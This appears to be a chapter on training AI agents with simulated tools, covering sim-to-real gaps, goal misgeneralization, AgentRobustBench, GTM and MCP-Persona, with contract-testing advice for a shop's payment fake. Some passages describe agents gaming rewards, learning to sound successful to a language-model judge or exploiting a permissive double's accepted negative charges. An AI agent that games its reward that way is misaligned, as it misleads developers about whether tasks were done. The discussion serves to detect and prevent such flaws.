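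A programmer might run a test a few dozen times and usually knows what the double leaves out. A training algorithm, though, may make millions of attempts, and it reinforces any that earn more reward, whatever the reason. If the shop's checkout sends no idempotency key, the fault affects only the checkout, and a programmer can find the line and correct it. An agent's habits, by contrast, are spread through the numbers that make up its model, and the same model may handle payments, e-mail and stock. If it has learned from a simulated payment tool that "OK" means the job is done, it might also skip the check after sending an e-mail.

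Experiments with games show that a habit can persist outside the situations that created it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

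The training levels never gave an agent that pursued the coin a higher reward than one that ran to the right. This is a case of no signal, unlike `FakePayments`, which is wrong about negative charges. The experiment tested the agents only on new levels of the same game, so it doesn't show that a habit from one tool carries over to another.

The same research suggests that varying the training levels can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough, though. In a maze game, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner where the cheese had usually been until the researchers spread the cheese over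 quite a large area.

A mixture of doubles could help in the address example too. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training attempts use a realistic double that fails on 10% of calls, and the rest use the double that never fails. If the agent can't tell which one it has, checking pays on average when

$$
0.98 - 0.014q > 1 - 0.1q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q > 0.23
$$

Nearly a quarter of the attempts would have to be realistic, because the other attempts discourage checking. In CoinRun, varying even 2% of the levels helped, since the unvaried levels there rewarded both habits equally. If the agent can tell the doubles apart, it may learn to check only with the unreliable one. Its behaviour with the real service would then depend on which double the service resembled.

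The agent's earlier training also matters. A language model that has read payment companies' documentation may send idempotency keys from the start, and training against a double that ignores keys wouldn't necessarily change that habit. A double that penalises checks would weaken it, but brief training might not remove it. Liu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether larger models, or models with more varied earlier training, close the sim-to-real gap without help, though experiments with language-model agents have begun to measure the gap.

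A flawed simulator can also be useful for teaching an agent to explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes training an exploration policy in the simulator, then using it to collect real-world data from which the agent learns the task. Exploring usually requires less precision than the task, so errors in the simulator do less harm. In the shop example, the agent would practise exploring on the fake, then learn the task from a limited number of calls to the payment company's test server.

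The shop can also design its software so that the agent doesn't need certain habits. For example, if the shop's adapter creates one idempotency key per order and sends it with every attempt, a retry won't charge the customer twice.

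## How well do simulated tools prepare agents for real ones?

In a few experiments, researchers trained agents on simulated tools and then tested them on the real ones. Agents trained on simulated web search did almost as well as agents trained on a real search service, but training on a simulated version of a less familiar tool broke down partway through. None of these experiments directly tested what agents learn from a permissive double, though several provide indirect evidence.

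### What developers use in place of real tools

The simplest training method doesn't run any tools. As with a mock, developers specify the expected call for each task in advance, and the agent earns a reward when its call has the right tool name and arguments. ToolRL, a published method for training language models to use tools, does this with about 4,000 tasks.

Other developers give the agent a simulated tool that responds to its calls. It may return a fixed response, like a stub, or store data and apply rules to it, like the fake `FakePayments`.

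A newer method uses a language model to simulate the tool. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent requests a customer's details. The model has no customer database, so it makes up an e-mail address, a date of birth and a credit card that fit the conversation so far.

| Simulated tool | Closest test double | Source of its answers | What it remembers |
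|---|---|---|---|
| List of correct calls | Mock | None, since a scorer only compares calls | Nothing |
| Fixed responses | Stub | A developer wrote them in advance | Nothing |
| Stateful program | Fake | Rules applied to stored data | Whatever the program stores |
| Language model | No close match | The model makes them up | Whatever is in its prompt |

A language model simulating a tool can answer calls that its developers never planned for, which a stub or a fake usually can't. But this also makes it easy for the model to accept a call the real tool would reject, and only its prompt keeps it from contradicting an earlier answer.

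### What agents do when a tool fails

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy 21 language models lose when something goes wrong around a tool call. It disrupted 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, most of them traced to bug reports for real agent software. In one report, LangChain, a popular library for building agents, set no default time limit on requests, so a slow tool could leave an agent waiting forever.

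Typing errors and reworded instructions lowered the models' scores by less than 5 percentage points on average. Extra tools with similar or identical names lowered most models' scores by 10 to 20 points, and misleading information about a tool's price or speed lowered scores by about 40 points.

Of the disturbances, runtime errors are the most closely related to test doubles, and they lower scores by about 30 points. The test program intercepts the model's first tool call, returns a fixed error message and gives the model one more turn. Meszaros would call this a saboteur. The model gets full credit if it then makes the correct call, and no credit if it gives up or makes a wrong one.

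Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce these losses by training a small model with 3 billion parameters. They kept ToolRL's method but replaced its clean tasks with disturbed ones, a form of domain randomisation. They left out runtime errors to test whether practice with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading names would also help with those. It helped somewhat, as the model trained on disturbed tasks lost 23.1 points under runtime errors, about 27% less than the 31.5 points lost by the model trained on clean tasks.

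The paper's detailed figures also allow a comparison with the same model before either kind of training:

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Correct with no disturbance | Correct after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 61% | 37% |
| Trained to imitate clean examples | 60% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | 64% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning on disturbed tasks | 64% | 41% |

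Reinforcement learning on clean tasks slightly improved the model's ordinary accuracy but made it worse at recovering from errors. Two other small models trained with ToolRL show the same pattern, though the drops are small (from 37% to 33%, and from 34% to 33%). Training by imitation did much more harm. Part of the 27% improvement therefore seems to come from reversing the harm done by training on clean tasks. Runtime errors still lowered the score of the model trained on disturbed tasks by 23.1 points from its undisturbed level, almost as much as the 23.7-point drop before any tool training.

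This fits the argument that an agent that never meets a failure in training has no reason to learn how to handle one. But it is only indirect evidence about permissive doubles. ToolRL compares the agent's calls with a fixed list, so no simulated tool accepted a call it should have refused. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on a tool that always works and the other on a tool that fails as often as the real service, then compare them on the real service.

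The model trained on disturbed tasks retried more often after a runtime error. Of 1,194 attempts with such an error, the model trained on clean tasks failed 808, including 380 in which it made no second call. The model trained on disturbed tasks failed 702, including 240 with no second call. It made a wrong second call in the other 462, compared with 428 for the model trained on clean tasks, so it didn't become more careful about what it sent.

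### Full credit for repeating a rejected login

Retrying a failed call isn't always right. One of the six error messages in AgentRobustBench reads "the supplied credentials are invalid or expired". A real service would reject the same call again if the credentials hadn't changed. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating the call, so it is itself a permissive double. An agent that stops and tells the user to renew the login scores zero.

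This affects the results considerably, because the models lost the most accuracy on errors where retrying immediately makes the least sense. The averages below cover all 21 models and come from the paper's detailed figures. The last column is based on how such errors usually work.

| Error | Average loss (percentage points) | What a careful agent would do first |
|---|---|---|
| Login rejected | 49 | Get valid credentials |
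| Too many requests | 43 | Wait |
| Reply has the wrong structure | 30 | Check whether the call went through, if it changes anything |
| Server error | 23 | The same check |
| Timeout | 15 | The same check |
| Unreadable reply | 14 | The same check |

Rejected logins and excess requests account for more than half of the loss. Without them, the average loss falls from 29 points to 21, and the loss for OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the study, falls from 28 to 10. The headline figure of 30 may therefore include some sensible decisions not to repeat a call, though Zhou and colleagues didn't count how many. About two fifths of the improvement from training on disturbed tasks also came from these two errors.

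Even after a timeout, repeating the call can be a mistake. Some of the benchmark's tasks require the agent to add an appointment to a calendar or open a bank account. If the first call succeeded and only the reply was lost, a repeat could create a second appointment or account, like the shop's double charge. The benchmark has no calendar or bank behind it, so it can't measure whether a repeat does harm. To score such tasks fairly, it would need a stateful double that sometimes completes the first call before reporting the error.

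The benchmark also leaves out tools that report success without doing anything, like the address service in the previous section. Zhou and colleagues found bug reports about this failure and list it as a possible addition. Their results may not hold for the strongest agents of 2026, because the open models they tested had at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models weren't reliably better at handling errors, as Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.

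### Training on invented answers

Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning in simulated and original versions of OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and e-mail. The original version used the benchmark's own software. In the simulated version, o4-mini made up each tool's reply based on descriptions of the tools, one worked example and the conversation so far.

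Both versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had already trained to imitate simulated examples. They then trained it further on tasks that involve one program and tested it on tasks that involve two or three:

| Further training | Two-program tasks | Three-program tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| In the original environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
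| In the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulated environment produced the better agent, although a tester would expect a less faithful double to produce a worse one. Most of the paper's percentages for OfficeBench fit a test of 51 two-program and 55 three-program tasks. If that was the test, the agent trained in simulation solved only about five more of the 106 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

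The comparison may also mix two changes. In the simulated environment, o4-mini set the reward by deciding at the end whether the agent had completed the task. If the original environment used OfficeBench's own checks instead, the agents differed in how they earned reward as well as in the replies they saw. When a language model acts as both tool and judge, the agent might also learn to sound successful without completing the task. That doesn't seem to have been a serious problem here, because the agent's scores on the benchmark itself went up.

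Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTM*, went further by training one small language model to imitate tools in general, using examples they generated for more than 20,000 tools. They then trained agents by reinforcement learning with this model, GTM, in place of real tools, and tested the agents on the real tools afterwards.

In the first experiment, agents learned to answer questions with a web search service. Training with the real service raised their score from 0.328 to 0.424. Training with GTM, the simulated tool, raised it to about 0.417, which is more than 90% of the improvement, and took about an hour and a half instead of nine hours.

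The second experiment used a document retrieval tool, and the researchers removed similar tools from GTM's training examples. Agents trained with the real tool improved from 0.21 to about 0.40 over 100 training steps. Agents trained only with GTM reached 0.34 by step 40, but then their performance collapsed, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors. Agents trained with GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the remaining 70 did as well as those trained with the real tool throughout, but training took only about 15% less time.

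In both experiments, the researchers gave GTM the correct answer to each question, which a real tool wouldn't have, and GTM based its replies on that answer. A real search can return nothing useful, so GTM was more permissive than a real tool in this respect. An agent that always gets a useful result has little reason to learn to rephrase a failed search. Yet the agents trained on simulated search did nearly as well with the real service, so this permissiveness did little measurable harm there. It might have contributed to the collapse in the retrieval experiment, but the paper doesn't separate its effect from that of other errors in the simulation.

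GTM learned to produce error messages too, but only for mistakes by the caller:

- an argument of the wrong type
- a missing argument
- an argument the tool doesn't have
- an unsuitable value

These lessons are useful, and they cover errors that a permissive double tends to miss. But the list omits faults on the tool's side, such as timeouts, which caused trouble for the models in AgentRobustBench.

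A third experiment used a tool that compiles and times programs for graphics chips. Ren and colleagues gave GTM extra training for this task, and using it in place of the real tool cut the agents' training time from 17 hours to an hour and a half. GTM failed to recognise 29% of the correct programs, and about 5% of the programs it marked as correct were wrong. The agents trained on it produced programs at least as fast as the standard version for 5% of tasks, compared with 8% for agents trained on the real tool and none for the untrained model.

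### Why a less faithful simulator might teach better

Developers use a test double to predict whether code will work with the real dependency. In training, the goal is to produce a good agent, and simulating the real tool exactly isn't always the best way to do that.

Li and colleagues attribute their result to better error messages. When a call failed, OfficeBench's own software returned a short, fixed message. The simulated version explained what was wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its next call. An agent that does this earns reward and learns from the attempt. With only a terse message, it may have to find the correction by luck.

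The shop's real payment service might answer a bad request with "invalid amount", while a simulated one could add that amounts must be whole numbers of cents. The agent would probably learn the unit sooner with the added explanation, but it might come to depend on explanations the real service never gives, so the developers could shorten the messages as training goes on. The double can word its messages differently and still teach the agent which calls work, but it has to reject the same calls as the real service, because a double that accepts dollars teaches the agent to send them.

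Simulation can also provide far more practice. Li and colleagues started with 76 recorded examples from OfficeBench and used language models to write 30,000 new ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the 76 originals solved 26% of the test tasks on average, and one trained to imitate the simulated examples solved 43%. When the two sets of examples were the same size, the models did about equally well on OfficeBench. The benefit there came from the number of examples, and real tools could also supply more if somebody paid for the calls and waited for the answers.

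Speed helps in a similar way. A developer who can train an agent in an hour and a half with a simulated search service can try six versions in the time it takes to train one with the real service. This is useful even if the simulated service is no better per attempt, provided that somebody checks the final agent on the real tool.

### Replaying real successes and failures

Of these comparisons, only the experiment with graphics chips shows how closely the simulated tools matched the originals call by call. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) also measured this in *MCP-Persona*, for a set of simulated workplace tools. They built the tools to evaluate agents, but the method would also work for tools used in training.

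Their benchmark covers applications tied to personal accounts, such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace application with chat and calendars. Researchers can't share real accounts, so they made copies of the tools in five steps:

1. People wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the live service through test accounts.
2. A language model altered those calls to make them fail, for example by leaving out a field or combining arguments that contradict each other.
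3. The researchers ran the altered calls on the live service as well, and a second language model checked that each failure was a genuine response to the bad call.
4. A language model read the results and wrote a Python program to imitate each tool.
5. Another generated program stored the data, so that an event an agent created would still be there on the next call.

The copies are fakes in the usual testing sense, although a language model wrote them. They can check that a calendar exists before adding an event to it. Such checks matter because weaker agents in the study sometimes passed a colleague's phone number to a tool that needed an internal user ID. A stub would accept the phone number, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to look up the ID.

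Wang and colleagues tested the copies on 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools. The real service had carried out 25 of these calls and returned errors for the other 25. Before replaying each call, the researchers restored the data that had existed at the time, so that a copy wouldn't fail just because a user was missing. They ran the same test on a second set of copies that a language model had built from the documentation alone.

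| | Built from documentation | Built from real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls wrongly rejected | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Invalid calls wrongly accepted | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Calls with the right outcome | 58% | 94% |

The tools built from documentation were too strict in some ways and too permissive in others. The researchers explain that they were too strict because the language model had added restrictions that Lark doesn't have. These tools also returned generic error messages, while the other set reproduced most of Lark's specific codes and formats. An agent that learned from the generic messages would not have practised reading the real ones.

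This supports the earlier point that an emulator built from documentation depends on a later comparison with the real service, as in Bhatnagar and colleagues' design. But the test covered only 50 calls, and with three mismatches, the true mismatch rate for calls like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If the language model had read some of the 50 calls when it wrote the tools, the 94% match rate would be too high. Because the researchers restored the data before every call, the test also doesn't show whether a copy drifts away from the real service over a long series of calls.

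### Testing practices that carry over

The same kind of replay would work for the shop. Each recording needs the state before the call, the call itself and what the payment company did:

```python
RECORDED = [
    # balance in cents, amount charged, real outcome
    (5000, 1999, "paid"),
    (0, 1999, "CardDeclined"),
    (5000, -500, "ValueError"),
]

def outcome(balance, cents):
    payments = FakePayments({"4242": balance})
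    try:
        payments.charge("4242", cents)
        return "paid"
    except Exception as error:
        return type(error).__name__

def test_fake_matches_recordings():
    for balance, cents, real in RECORDED:
        assert outcome(balance, cents) == real
```

The test fails on the third recording because `FakePayments` accepts a negative charge. This is a contract test that uses saved results, so the shop can run it before every training session without contacting the payment company.

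The recordings should include plenty of failed calls. If 95% of them were successful calls, a double that accepted everything would match 95% of the outcomes and look accurate. The shop should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected calls separately, as MCP-Persona's results allow, because an agent learns different things from the two errors.

A fake used in tests should raise an error for features it lacks, because a programmer will see the error. In training, the agent sees it instead. If `FakePayments` raised an ordinary error whenever the agent asked for a partial refund, the agent would learn not to make partial refunds, even though the real company allows them. The training program should instead stop the attempt, leave it out of the reward calculation and save the call for a developer to examine. If many attempts end this way, the developer needs to extend the fake, since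 the agent is getting no practice on those tasks.

A simulated tool also needs to keep its state from one call to the next, a weak point for language models. Ren and colleagues had another model judge GTM's replies in conversations with several turns, and 86.7% of the replies passed every check. If each reply independently had that chance of passing, all ten replies in a ten-call task would pass only about 24% of the time. The judge checked whether the replies were plausible and consistent, not whether a real tool would have given them, so the share that matched a real tool's replies could be even lower.

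The shop could avoid much of this by using ordinary code to check the arguments, update the balances and determine whether a charge succeeds. A language model would write only the free text, such as a customer's complaint, so nothing it made up could change how payments work.

Finally, developers should *test the finished agent on the real service*, just as programmers run some integration tests after many fast tests with doubles. Ren and colleagues could see how well their simulated training had worked because they tested every agent on the real tools. A small number of real tasks can reveal a common fault. In the previous section's example, an agent that never checks whether an address was saved fails 10% of the time. Its chance of completing 50 real tasks without a failure is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A fault that affects 1% of tasks would go undetected in the same test about 60% of the time.

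In the address example, the developers would also have to look up each address afterwards to confirm it was saved, because the service replies "OK" either way. For payments, the final tasks should include a few lost replies.

### Where the comparison with testing breaks down

A test double only has to respond correctly to the few calls the code makes. A learning agent may also try an empty card number, a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and many other calls that no developer would think to put in a contract test.

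Replaying a fixed set of recordings therefore isn't enough. The shop could sample the agent's calls during training, send them to the payment company's test server and compare the outcomes. The sample has to favour successful attempts. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a negative amount. A random sample of 100 calls has less than a 10% chance of including it, but a sample of the attempts with the highest reward is much more likely to include it if the trick earns a high reward. The shop also has to repeat the comparison as the agent changes, because an early check may not be enough. In GTM's retrieval experiment, the agents improved for 40 steps before they collapsed.

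Strict doubles also lose some of their advantage in training, because a developer investigates a false test failure, while an agent learns to do something else. The documentation-based copies of Lark rejected 13 of 25 valid calls, and an agent trained on them might avoid much of what Lark can do. Its developers would see no failing test, and its reward could keep rising as it learned to work around the false restrictions. To find the problem, they would have to check the calls the double rejects against the real service, as well as the calls it accepts.
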